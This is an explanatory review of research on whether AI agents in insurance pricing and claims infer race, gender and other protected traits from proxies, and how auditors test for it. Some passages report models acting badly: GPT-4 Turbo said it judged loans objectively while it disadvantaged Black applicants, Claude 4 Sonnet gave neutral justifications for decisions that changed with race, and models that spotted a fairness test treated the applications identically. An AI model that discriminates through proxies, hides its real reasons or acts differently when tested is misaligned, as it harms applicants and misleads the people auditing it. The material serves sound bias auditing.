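Medical files often state the patient's age and sex, and many diagnoses reveal a disability. Race is less obvious. Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Write It Like You See It*, removed explicit mentions of race from clinical notes and trained machine learning models to identify patients' self-reported race from the remaining text. The models succeeded where human experts could not, which shows that deleting mentions of race does not remove the information from the file. Because the researchers trained the models for this task, their result doesn't measure how much a general-purpose agent would notice.

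Pharmacy records can be just as revealing about health. Insulin points to diabetes, and prenatal vitamins suggest a pregnancy. An agent could make these inferences from its general training, without any training on the insurer's data. But models' accuracy on names and Reddit comments doesn't show how much they could infer about race or religion from a list of ordinary prescriptions.

A portrait, such as the one on a scanned driver's license, may add little to what a recent model can already infer from the name. An earlier model by Lee and Velez used names and photographs to identify the race of American elected officials, and it was correct 88.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.5 percent for BISG. Gemini 3.0 Flash reached 90.4 percent when Dasanaike gave it only the officials' names and locations. A portrait could add much more if the insurer had hidden the name.

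Most claim photographs show a dented car or a leaking roof. Blier-Wong points out that a picture of roof damage may also show expensive vehicles, which are unrelated to the damage but suggest the household's income. The street behind a damaged car could similarly give clues about a neighborhood. These inferences are plausible, and *Beyond Data Privacy* describes research on profiling people from images and videos, but most of that research concerns social media, where people post pictures of themselves and their lives.

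### Testing for information inside a model

A guessing test depends on the model's willingness to answer. Researchers can avoid this by probing, which looks for the trait in the numbers that a model computes while it reads. The researcher runs many files through the model, saves these numbers for each file, and trains a simple classifier to predict the trait from them. A common choice is logistic regression:

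P(D = 1 | z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

Here z is the list of numbers for one file, D is 1 if the person belongs to the group, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The researcher then tests the probe on people whose files were not used in training. If 70 percent of them belong to one group, always predicting that group gives 70 percent accuracy, so the probe has to do better than that.

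*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tests whether a classifier can estimate the ages of the 300 invented authors in SynthPAI using only values from a language model's internal memory of their text. The estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for guessing the median age every time. They were closer than the median for 216 authors and further off for 84.

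The same approach works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that an insurer might feed into a pricing formula. Dasanaike trained a logistic classifier on embeddings of voters' names, using a language model's guesses about their race as training labels. The classifier was nearly as accurate as BISG without using Census tables. The embeddings therefore contained information about race, although the classifier never received anyone's recorded race.

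Deleting a characteristic from an insurer's database does not remove signs of it from existing embeddings. Blier-Wong explains that developers train a general-purpose encoder, the model that produces embeddings, for many uses, so it may keep much more information than any one task needs. For example, an embedding of a claim note can retain signs of the claimant's language background along with the injury. If the insurer reuses the embedding, those signs can also carry over from a task where the law allows their use, such as estimating reserves, to one where it does not, such as pricing.

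A failed probe does not prove that the information is missing, since a more flexible classifier might find it. The information may also be usable only when combined with another variable. Suppose most customers named Lee are Asian in one ZIP code and Black in another. The name's embedding alone cannot distinguish the two groups, but the embedding and the ZIP code together can. Blier-Wong therefore recommends trying to predict the trait from the ordinary rating variables alone, from the embedding alone, and from both together. All three tests require customers whose trait the insurer knows, and many insurers do not record race or religion. An insurer that rents access to a commercial model usually cannot obtain the model's internal numbers either.

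A successful probe, like a correct guess, shows that information about the prohibited characteristic is available to the agent, but not that the agent uses it. Deleting the whole embedding and recalculating the premiums would not show whether the agent uses it either, because the deletion would also remove what the embedding contained about the injury or the roof, and a change in price could come from losing that instead.

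## Audits that change one detail of an applicant or claimant

A counterfactual audit tests whether a detail such as a name changes a decision. The researcher gives a model the same file twice, changes only that detail, and compares the answers. If the outcome is a claim payment, the effect of replacing name A with name B is an average over n files:

effect = (1/n) × Σ [payment for file i with name B − payment for file i with name A]

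The method is older than language models. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes how Fair Housing Act enforcement has relied on pairs of home buyers with similar backgrounds who differ in a trait such as race, to test whether real estate agents recommend the same areas to both. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan applied the idea to hiring by answering job advertisements with fictitious résumés that had randomly assigned names. Résumés with names such as Emily and Greg received about 50 percent more callbacks than those with names such as Lakisha and Jamal. Lippens (2023), in *Computer says 'no'*, was among the first to repeat the exercise with a chatbot, asking ChatGPT to rate fictitious applicants in 34,560 combinations of vacancy and CV.

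A language model is easier to audit than an employer in one respect, because a model that handles each request separately cannot compare two copies of a résumé that differ only in the name. An employer who received both would notice. Researchers still have to separate the effect of the name from the model's variation between runs.

### Gender in 1,388 vehicle claims

*Beyond the Binary* (Huang, Shamim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on insurance. The researchers took 1,388 vehicle claims from a public dataset, each with a photograph of the damage and details such as the vehicle's value and the policy's coverage limits. They used GPT-4o to write a short account of each accident that gave no hint of the claimant's gender. They instructed each model to act as a careful claims assessor, judge the severity of the damage, estimate the repair cost, decide whether the claim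 was eligible and set the payment.

The researchers varied three parts of the file. The gender field was Male, Female, Non-binary or Not Specified, and the matching names were James, Mary, Alex and Taylor, respectively. The file either included or omitted the name, and either included or omitted the account of the accident. This 4 by 2 by 2 design gives 16 versions of each claim, which makes 22,208 evaluations per model and 133,248 across all six.

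GPT-4o produced seven of the nine statistically significant differences, all in the size of the payment.

| What the file contained | GPT-4o's significant differences in average payment |
|---|---|
| Name and account | Not Specified $157 above Female and $142 above Non-binary |
| Name, no account | Not Specified $288 above Female, $242 above Non-binary and $147 above Male; Male $128 above Female |
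| Account, no name | Non-binary $236 above Male |
| Neither | None |

GPT-5 had one significant difference by gender. When the file had a name but no account, its payment was $136 higher for claimants whose gender was Not Specified than for Male claimants. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had one. When the file had an account but no name, it found 91.2 percent of Non-binary claimants eligible, compared with 89.4 percent of those whose gender was Not Specified. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had none. No model's ratings of damage severity differed significantly by gender.

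Huang and colleagues corrected for the 24 comparisons they made for each model and outcome, but six models and three outcomes make 432 comparisons. Applying the same correction to all 432 leaves only four significant differences, all in GPT-4o and all favoring files that said Not Specified and carried the name Taylor. The single findings for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are no longer significant, and neither is the only difference between men and women.

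Removing the name made that advantage disappear, so GPT-4o may have been responding to "Taylor" and not to the missing gender. The study used only one name per gender value, so its results cannot separate these two explanations. Huang and colleagues also emphasize that without the name, a new difference appeared in favor of Non-binary claimants over men, but this is one of the results that are no longer statistically significant under the broader correction. They did not test directly whether removing the name changed the size of any gap.

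A lack of significant differences also doesn't prove that the other models treat everyone equally. The p-value for GPT-4o's $128 difference between men and women implies a standard error of about $49. With that much noise, an audit would usually miss a true difference of $50, and it would need seven to eight times as many claims to have an 80 percent chance of detecting one.

Equal claims should receive equal payments, so a reliable difference is an error whichever group it favors. Huang and colleagues estimate that gaps like GPT-4o's would shift roughly $200,000 to $950,000 a year at a mid-sized insurer with 165,000 annual claims, if 1 to 2 percent of claimants left their gender unspecified.

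The study varies a field that states gender, so it tests whether a model uses a characteristic written in the file, not whether it infers one from permitted data. Its only evidence about proxies comes from the names, and it provides no evidence about race.

*AI-Based Claims Handling* (Winder, Hommel and Hildebrand, 2025) is the closest earlier study. It compared language models with human insurance clerks on standard exam cases, tested the models for accuracy and bias on simulated claims in four kinds of insurance, and compared their assessments of real claims with those of an expert claims administrator. The models were almost perfect on simple claims and up to 94 percent accurate on complex ones. The abstract mentions the bias test but doesn't include its result. According to Huang and colleagues, the test compared only men and women and used one version of the prompt.

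### When a spread between groups is only noise

Morla and colleagues built AgentFairBench to test the effect of names in hiring, lending and medical triage. Lending is the closest to underwriting, because the model approves or refuses an application and then sets a price, an interest rate tier from 1 to 5. Each applicant appears under six names, which suggest a White, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The researchers collected 7,909 decisions from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

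Their most useful contribution for other auditors is a statistical correction. Suppose that a model's suggested payment for one claim varies from call to call with a standard deviation of $100. If the variation follows a normal distribution, two calls on the identical file differ by $113 on average. Six calls on the identical file are $253 apart on average from lowest to highest, simply because six draws are more likely than two to include an extreme value. An auditor who sends the file under six names, finds a spread of $253 and divides it by the $113 will get about 2.25, and may conclude that the names more than doubled the variation although they had no effect. In general, where R₆ is the range of six answers and R₂ the difference between two:

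E[R₆] / E[R₂] = 2.534σ / 1.128σ ≈ 2.25

Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an earlier draft, which reported a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity. They now compare the spread across six names with the spread expected from six repeated calls with the same name. Under the old method, 32 of 40 combinations of model, task and prompt appeared to exceed the noise, compared with 10 under the new one. Those 10 did so mostly because the open model gave nearly identical answers on repeated calls, which left almost no noise to exceed.

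A second test checks for a small but consistent preference, which may not widen the spread. It shuffles the group labels among each applicant's six scores 10,000 times and counts how often the group averages are at least as far apart as they were with the real labels.

Only Haiku and Llama have complete lending results. The spreads in the table are in interest rate tiers. "Decisions changed" is the largest share of applicants whose approval differed between the White male name and a name from another group.

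| Prompt | Haiku: spread | Haiku: spread ÷ noise | Haiku: decisions changed | Llama: spread | Llama: decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 0.78 | 0.75 | 8% | 0.08 | 0% |
| Decide directly, longer instructions | 0.67 | 0.71 | 17% | 0.04 | 0% |
| Reason first | 0.69 | 0.72 | 8% | 0.25 | 8% |
| Imagine a panel debate | 0.69 | 0.72 | 17% | 0.04 | 0% |
| May request more information | 0.83 | 0.82 | 8% | 1.08 | 8% |

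Haiku's spread was below the noise level under every prompt, so changing the name affected its rates no more than repeating the same prompt would have. Llama's spread of 1.08 tiers was 2.4 times its noise level, but the shuffling test showed no consistent order among the groups in that result or any other lending result.

This is only partly reassuring, because the lending test has just 12 applicants. In hiring, the shuffling test found a consistent order in four combinations of model and prompt, with White male names scoring lowest by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. None of the four results was significant until the researchers increased the number of profiles from 12 to 24, so the lending test could easily have missed an effect of that size.

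The "agents" in AgentFairBench are simple. Every condition is a single model call, and even the panel debate takes place inside one reply. A model that requests more information receives none and decides anyway. Morla and colleagues found no significant difference between groups in how often the models made such requests, which is the nearest thing in this literature to a test of unequal document requests. But a benchmark without working tools cannot show whether an agent searches court records for some applicants and not for others.

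Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 12 AgentFairBench profiles for each task to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, under 40 pairs of first and last names. The models rated each application, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction, and it made no difference whether the models submitted decisions by calling a software function or by writing them as text. In lending, the results rule out a gap in ratings as large as 0.09 points on a five-point scale, but they do not rule out a small penalty in rankings. Insurers mostly decide one application at a time, so the ratings and yes-or-no decisions are more relevant to them than the rankings.

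When the models ranked four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, they gave all four the same rank. Asked afterwards what the request was for, they described it as a fairness or bias test 89 percent of the time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. An auditor who presents nearly identical applications together therefore learns almost nothing about how the model would rank real ones.

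### Mortgage applications

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of harm to Black applicants. The researchers added a credit score and the applicant's race to real mortgage applications, varied both, and asked models, mainly GPT-4 Turbo, whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. When they asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loans, they got the answer that it relied on objective criteria.

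The model's recommendations did not match that reply. It recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications, and its recommended interest rates were 0.35 percentage points higher. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a white applicant's for the same chance of approval. Among applicants with low credit scores, the gaps grew to 13.3 percentage points in approvals and 0.47 percentage points in interest rates. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar patterns.

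The researchers then replaced the explicit statement of race with names that signal race, and in another version with cities that have larger or smaller Black populations. Both versions showed disparities. The city test is unusually relevant to insurance because location is one of the main permitted proxies, but cities also differ in ways unrelated to race. In separate data on actual loans, Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates, which suggests that the gap reflects a stereotype rather than a sound forecast.

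A later experiment found no such gap. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England created 1,500 pairs of synthetic mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was associated with Black or White people. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence, and the main results held in two other open models. The experiment used different models and synthetic applications, and never stated the applicant's race, so it is not a strict replication.

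The researchers also examined the numbers that the model computes as it processes a file. The average difference between files with Black- and White-associated names grew through almost all of the model's 48 layers (the successive stages of its computation), even though the decisions came out equal. When the researchers multiplied this difference by 5 to 40 and added it back at certain layers, they could reverse nearly all decisions of some kinds, for example turning approvals for White-associated names into denials. This shows that the information can affect a decision when amplified, but not that an ordinary name has that effect.

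### Instructions that work until the file gets realistic

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points, even though the file still stated the applicant's race.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested how well such instructions prevent bias in hiring. They changed the names on real résumés and tried four different warnings against bias. In a simple setting, all four kept the gaps in interview rates between groups close to zero. The researchers then added ordinary details about the employer, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same warnings in place, the gaps grew to as much as 12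 percentage points. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The bias consistently favored Black over White candidates and women over men.

Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. An underwriting agent's instructions are much closer to the realistic setting than the simple one, since they contain the company's name, its risk appetite and often pages of guidelines. An insurer that tests its anti-bias warning on a short sample file could therefore get a result that does not hold for the full prompt.

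Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender. The model never mentioned either trait in its reasoning and gave neutral justifications instead. A claims manager who reviews an agent's written explanation for a low offer could therefore find nothing wrong with it, even if the agent would have offered more to a claimant with a different name.

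### Removing names and editing the model

Insurers could also leave the name out of the file, which helps most when nothing else in the file indicates the person's group. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman in situations such as two competing mortgage applications. Across the situations where being chosen was a benefit, the models picked the woman 56.4 percent of the time. Deleting the gender field reduced this only to 54.1 percent, probably because the first names still indicated gender. Differences by ethnicity were already tiny, and deleting the ethnicity field left the groups about equal.

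A file without a name may still contain clues to the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signaled a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory signaled a White one. The models favored the candidates from Howard and Morehouse. A college can also signal prestige or a region, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

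Stronger evidence came from the researchers' own remedy, which edits the numbers inside the model. They ran a separate set of synthetic files through the model and found the direction in which its internal numbers differ, on average, between Black and White people. A direction here is a weighted combination of those numbers, much like the one a probe uses. They did the same for gender. Then, while the model reads a new file, the edit moves its position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups:

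v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v is the list of internal numbers, u is the direction and b is the midpoint. If White files average 2 along the race direction and Black files average 8, the edit sets every file's value along that direction to 5.

The edit reduced the gaps in all four open models the researchers tested, usually to below 1 percentage point and always to below 2.5. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction. This suggests that the models were inferring race from the college and acting on it. The result is some of the most direct evidence in this literature of proxy discrimination in the broad sense, but it concerns hiring, and the bias is not the kind people usually worry about.

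Pope and Sydnor's remedy for pricing formulas ends with a similar step, giving every customer the same value for the prohibited characteristic. But they first estimate how much each group costs, so their method can separate theft risk from group membership. The internal edit uses no claims data, and nobody has tested whether it would preserve an agent's legitimate use of a ZIP code.

The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of language models' general ability, by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two versions of Gemma 3. A more serious obstacle is that insurers usually can't access a commercial model's internal numbers. They could ask the provider to make the edit, but would have to rely on the provider's word that it worked.

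### Why the studies disagree

These experiments produced conflicting results about which group the models favor. Bowen and colleagues found large gaps against Black applicants, Karvonen and Marks found gaps in favor of Black applicants, and Tripathy and Buckmann found none. Recent audits of résumé screening mostly match Karvonen and Marks's results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports gaps of 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points in favor of Black-coded names, though one model favored White-coded names. *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes an experiment in which researchers changed names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts, and the models rated women and people of color above White men.

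Audit results differ partly because the models differ. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* applies one method to 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the current generation, so the method cannot explain the differences it finds between them. Developers have trained newer models to avoid discrimination, and some researchers think this training overcorrects. A pattern that held in 2024 may therefore have weakened or reversed by 2026. However, the age of the models cannot fully explain the results, because Bowen and colleagues found gaps that disadvantaged Black applicants in several generations of models.

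The setting matters too. Karvonen and Marks tested Gemma 3 12B, as did Tripathy and Buckmann. The model treated the groups equally on short mortgage files and simple hiring prompts, but not on hiring prompts that described the employer. Karvonen and Marks removed the language about diversity, which seemed a likely cause, from one company's description, but the commercial models' bias stayed about the same.

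Results may also depend on whether the model sees one applicant or several. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid found that models favored minority applicants when rating them individually but penalized some of them when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran tested this explanation in hiring, lending and triage and did not find the reversal, but they found that being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did. Rozado found that models chose the first of two candidates 57.2 percent of the time when being chosen was a benefit. An insurer that asks an agent to rank a batch of claims should therefore shuffle their order, even if it finds no bias from names.

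Mistakes in the audits also account for some of the disagreement. One is the error over six groups that Morla and colleagues corrected. In another case, Vohra and Ravikiran describe a gap of 0.32 rating points that appeared when they reworded the instructions, but the Black and White names in that part of the experiment had been attached to different applications. On the same applications, the rewording changed the gap by only 0.01.

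When a recent model reads a short, standard file in which only the name signals race, changing the name probably has little or no effect. The effect can be much larger in a longer, more realistic prompt. Its direction is hard to predict, and laws such as the Texas ban on race-based rates protect every race, so an audit that looks only for harm to minority applicants could miss a violation.

### What stays in the file when the name changes

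Names can suggest social class, age and a family's familiarity with American naming habits, as well as race. If an agent quotes a higher price to an applicant with a Black-coded name, it may be reacting to the low income that the name suggests. That could still harm Black customers, but it would need a different remedy. Using many names per group prevents one unusual name from deciding the result, but it does not separate race from class when the two are correlated across the whole list.

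A more serious limit for insurance is that changing one field leaves every other proxy unchanged. Suppose an agent quotes the unawareness prices from the earlier theft example, $660 in North and $440 in South, whatever the applicant's name. An audit that changes only names will correctly show that they have no effect on the price, but it will miss the proxy effect, which comes entirely from the address and accounts for $120 of the $220 gap.

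This test is harder to run when the agent uses tools. If an auditor changes the name on an application, the agent may find no driving record, or a stranger's. To avoid this, the auditor has to change the name in every database the agent can reach and rerun the whole process, including the searches and document requests. None of the audits described here did this.

Audit results also become outdated, so Huang and colleagues recommend a new audit after every change to the model, the prompt or the data fields. This is sensible but expensive when providers release new versions every few months and each audit needs thousands of calls.

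An auditor can change the address instead of the name, which tests the proxy that matters most in auto insurance. But local risks change with the address, so the auditor needs data on actual losses to tell how much of the price difference is justified.

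## Experiments that compare a model's use of a proxy with what it predicts

Suppose an auditor changes only the ZIP code on an application and the agent's quote rises by $50. If customers in the new ZIP code cost $50 more to insure, the agent responded correctly to the information. If they cost the same, the increase had no basis in cost. If they cost $200 more, the agent underused the information. An ordinary counterfactual audit can't distinguish these cases because it records only the $50 change.

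*Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes an audit that tells such cases apart by comparing how much a model's decisions change when fields are changed with what those fields predict. Wu and Xiao ran it in August 2026, with further tests in October, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra. The task was medical triage, not insurance. In the main tests the patients were simulated, so they knew exactly what every field predicted.

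### Eighty examples and a regression

Each prompt describes two patients, and the model must choose which to treat first. In the main version, each patient has twelve numeric fields. Eight always contribute to the patient's true risk. The other four are proxies, whose values tend to be higher in one of two hidden groups. Group membership, which stands for a trait such as race, never appears in the prompt and has no effect of its own on risk. The researchers set how much of the variation in risk comes from the proxies, from none to about a third. They also list eighty earlier patients in the prompt, with their fields and risk scores, and ask the model to find the pattern.

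The researchers then measure reliance, meaning how far the decision moves when only the proxy inputs change. They take the patient with the higher true risk, called the target, and replace the target's proxy values with those the target would have as a member of each group. They change nothing else about either patient.

reliance = share of choices for the target with group 1 values − share with group 0 values

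The model gets each of the 99 pairs of patients in both orders, so each share comes from 198 choices. If the model picks the target 42 more times with the group 1 values, its reliance is 42/198, or about 21 percentage points.

For comparison, Wu and Xiao make the same replacements and let a Bayesian linear regression choose. They fit it to the same eighty examples, which gives each field a weight:

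θ̂ = (XᵀX + 0.25 × I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X holds the examples' fields, y their risk scores, and I is the identity matrix. The 0.25 comes from the assumed noise in the scores and pulls every weight slightly toward zero, which reduces the effect of coincidences in the examples. The formula contains no information about which fields are useless. However, the regression assumes that risk is a weighted sum of the fields, an advantage that the language models did not have.

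### Reliance that hardly followed the evidence

When the proxies predicted nothing, the regression's reliance on them was zero, while the models' reliance ranged from 21 to 29 points. The table shows the results as the researchers made the proxies more predictive.

| Reliance, in percentage points | No predictive value | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.0 | 4.0 | 13.1 | 23.2 |
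| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 23.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 24.2 | 22.2 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3.7-max | 25.3 | 28.3 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, August | 29.3 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, average of two October runs | 21.2 | 26.3 | 31.3 | 28.0 |

Wu and Xiao summarize each row by fitting a line:

model's reliance = α + γ × regression's reliance

A slope γ of 1 would mean that the model adjusted as much as the regression did, and a slope of 0 would mean that it did not adjust at all. The slope was 0.05 pooled over Sonnet, DeepSeek and Qwen. For GPT-5.6 Terra's October runs, it was 0.28, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.53.

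DeepSeek's reliance on the proxy was 24 points when the right answer was 0 and 21 points when the right answer was 23. An auditor who tested it only with a strong proxy would wrongly conclude that it weighed the proxy well, even though its reliance barely changed with the proxy's strength.

The excess appeared again when the researchers generated two new populations and retested DeepSeek and Qwen. But the models were bad at the task overall. With eighty examples and useless proxies, they ranked 30 to 38 percent of the pairs wrongly, compared with 2 percent for the regression. Every useless field was linked to the hidden group, so the experiment cannot show whether models overuse group-linked fields more than other useless ones. The models also had to learn from a table of numbers without software, whereas an agent that can run code could fit the regression itself.

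When the prompt stated the scoring rule with its weights, Sonnet made almost no errors in a six-field version, and its reliance on the proxies was exactly zero. An agent given the insurer's formula is therefore probably much safer than one that has to infer the formula from old files.

A model's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much it relied on useless proxies. In one test where the models were given no examples, all four had error rates between 30 and 32 percent, but their reliance on these proxies ranged from −1 to 16 points. An insurer that compared only accuracy would have had almost no reason to prefer one model to another.

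### Ordered labels and field names

Wu and Xiao suspected that the models were treating the proxies as scales on which a higher number means greater need. To test this, they divided each proxy into four bins and labeled the bins either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions carried the same information, and the proxies still predicted nothing.

| Reliance, in percentage points | Ordered levels | Arbitrary codes | Difference (95% interval) |
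|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6 | −1.5 | 10.1 (3.0 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 (0.5 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.7-max | 26.8 | 10.1 | 16.7 (5.6 to 27.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 10.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 (−1.5 to 12.6) |

All four models relied more on the ordered levels than on the arbitrary codes, though DeepSeek's difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.6 Terra's figures average two runs, and in the first run it relied slightly more on the codes. Qwen still moved by 10 points with arbitrary codes, so the apparent scale explains only part of its excess reliance.

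Field names also affected how much the models relied on the proxies. The proxies originally had invented biomarker names. When the researchers replaced these with terms such as "residential risk factor" and "occupation exposure score", reliance without examples fell by 7 points in DeepSeek and 21 in Sonnet, with the other two models in between. The models may have learned to be careful with fields that suggest a social group. Some of the new names also changed the meaning, since a high "community health index" suggests less need for treatment, not more.

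That apparent caution disappeared when the prompt included examples. Sonnet's reliance on the renamed fields rose from −1 to 19 points, and it was still 16 points when the researchers adjusted the examples to remove any correlation between the proxies and the risk scores. An underwriting agent that seems careful when given only an application could therefore behave differently once the insurer adds past cases to its instructions.

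Sensitivity to presentation is a general weakness of language models. *Robustness is Important* (2025) reports that renaming variables, reordering columns or changing the data format could alter the size of a model's prediction error on the same data by as much as 82 percent. Wu and Xiao further show that this sensitivity can consistently favor one group.

### Hospital records and the Medicaid test

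Wu and Xiao also tested Sonnet on records of real diabetes patients from American hospitals. The model had to choose which of two discharged patients should get a follow-up call first. The researchers fitted an outcome rule that predicts readmission within thirty days from nine clinical fields. The proxies were the payer for the hospital stay and the source of the admission. The rule did not use either proxy, and their categories have no natural order. The prompt never mentioned race, but the researchers replaced a patient's proxy categories with ones drawn from the other racial group's distribution.

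Across 1,200 pairs, the replacements changed Sonnet's choices by 0.2 points on average, compared with 1.3 for the regression. This fits the idea that models overuse fields mainly when they can read them as scales. The result is weak evidence about the payer field, though, because the replacements rarely changed the payer.

A second test changed the insurance directly, from Blue Cross/Blue Shield, a private insurer, to Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes. This time the researchers gave Medicaid some weight in the outcome rule and rescored the examples to match. The correct shift for a decision maker who knew the rule was 10.4 points, but Sonnet shifted by 40.3 points.

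So a model can also rely heavily on an unordered category. The model here may have combined what the examples showed with what it learned about Medicaid patients in pretraining. Some of that knowledge could be accurate, but an insurer could not cite it as actuarial support for a price difference.

### Neighborhoods and unequal amounts of evidence

Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, asked seven models to rate, from 1 to 10, how safe it was to walk alone at night in 186 neighborhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles, and compared the ratings with recorded violent crime. For most of the models, map coordinates hardly changed the ratings, but neighborhood names changed them a lot, and the ratings generally fell where crime was higher.

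In Los Angeles, the names also lowered ratings for neighborhoods with more Hispanic residents, even after the researchers accounted for crime and income. With both held equal, GPT-4o-mini rated a neighborhood that was 78 percent Hispanic 1.14 points less safe than one that was 11 percent Hispanic. Stating the neighborhood's actual crime ranking in the prompt did not remove the penalty. Hiding the name removed it, but also removed the accurate information about crime that the name conveyed.

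The same analysis did not work in Chicago, where the share of Black residents and the crime rate are too closely correlated to separate. Insurers would face this problem with their own loss data in highly segregated cities. Crime is also a less precise benchmark than the known rule in Wu and Xiao's simulation, since recorded violence is not the only thing that makes a street unsafe. The study is still a reason for insurers to check how an agent reacts to neighborhood names, especially when its instructions already include theft rates.

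Another experiment varied the amount of evidence about each group but kept the ratio of good to bad acts the same. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, described 18 good and 8 bad acts by members of one community, and 9 good and 4 bad acts by members of a smaller one. Nine models chose a teammate from the smaller community only 15 percent of the time on average, compared with 46 percent for human participants.

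Mai and colleagues treat 50 percent as the correct figure, which is debatable. A simple Bayesian estimate that starts with no preference puts the chance of a good act at 19/28, or 67.9 percent, in the larger community and 10/15, or 66.7 percent, in the smaller one, so someone who followed it would always choose the larger community. A control test provides stronger evidence. In that test, the larger community had 16 good and 8 bad acts, which made the smaller one better by either method, yet four models chose the smaller community only 22 to 35 percent of the time. If underwriting agents behave similarly, applicants from groups that an insurer has seldom covered could do worse simply because there are fewer good reports about them.

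### Credit bands and area scores

Wu and Xiao recommend that audits start with fields such as credit bands, income bands and area scores, whose values have a clear order and often differ between groups. Their experiments include no insurance decisions, so applying their triage result to underwriting is an inference. They also tested ordered labels only on proxies with no predictive value, whereas credit-based insurance scores do predict claims. The inference is strongest where a file contains a band or score and the agent's guidelines don't specify how much weight to give it.

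An insurer could make this comparison with existing methods. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) fits a regression to the scores that Gemini 2.0 gave job candidates, and a weighted sum of the candidates' characteristics explains 90 percent of the variation. An insurer could vary credit band and territory across many test applications and use the same method to estimate the weight its agent implicitly gives each one. Suppose the agent's quotes rise by 25 percent with each step down in credit band, but the insurer's claims data support an increase of only 10 percent. The agent then relies too much on credit, even if its quotes are accurate on average.

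Researchers could replace the ordered bands with arbitrary codes, and supply past cases that show what each code predicts, to help determine whether the display is part of the cause.

### Where accurate use is still proxy discrimination

Even an agent that gives a proxy exactly the weight its predictions justify can break the law. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are in a low credit band and half in a high one. Being in the low band itself adds $80 to a customer's expected cost. Members of group 1 cost $100 more than members of group 0 in either band, for a reason the insurer does not record. They make up 70 percent of the low band and 30 percent of the high band. A regression of claims on credit band then finds a difference of:

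80 + (0.7 − 0.3) × 100 = $120

An agent that charges the low band $120 more matches the regression and passes the audit. But $40 of that difference comes only from the band's association with group 1, and it makes members of that group pay more on average. This is proxy discrimination under Prince and Schwarcz's (2020) definition. An agent that charged the discrimination-free difference of $80 would have a shortfall of $40, so a regulator who required agents to match the regression would require proxy discrimination.

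An agent could even pass the same audit while discriminating openly. If the file stated each customer's group, the regression would support charging group 1 an extra $100. The audit does catch an agent that charges more based on a neighborhood stereotype with no predictive value.

Wu and Xiao state that their audit does not settle what is lawful. Their simulation could not have revealed the problem, because its hidden group affects risk only through the proxies, whereas the $40 in the example arises because group membership predicts cost in some other way. An insurer that knows its customers' groups could fix this by calculating the reference with Pope and Sydnor's procedure, which gives $80. Where a state bans the use of credit history, the lawful reliance is zero, whatever the band predicts.

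*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes a related check that adds race to a regression and looks for variables whose coefficients shift. *PopResume* (2026) divides a hiring model's response to group membership into one part that runs through job qualifications and another that runs through demographic proxies. This division is close to the one the law requires, but someone first has to decide which fields count as qualifications.

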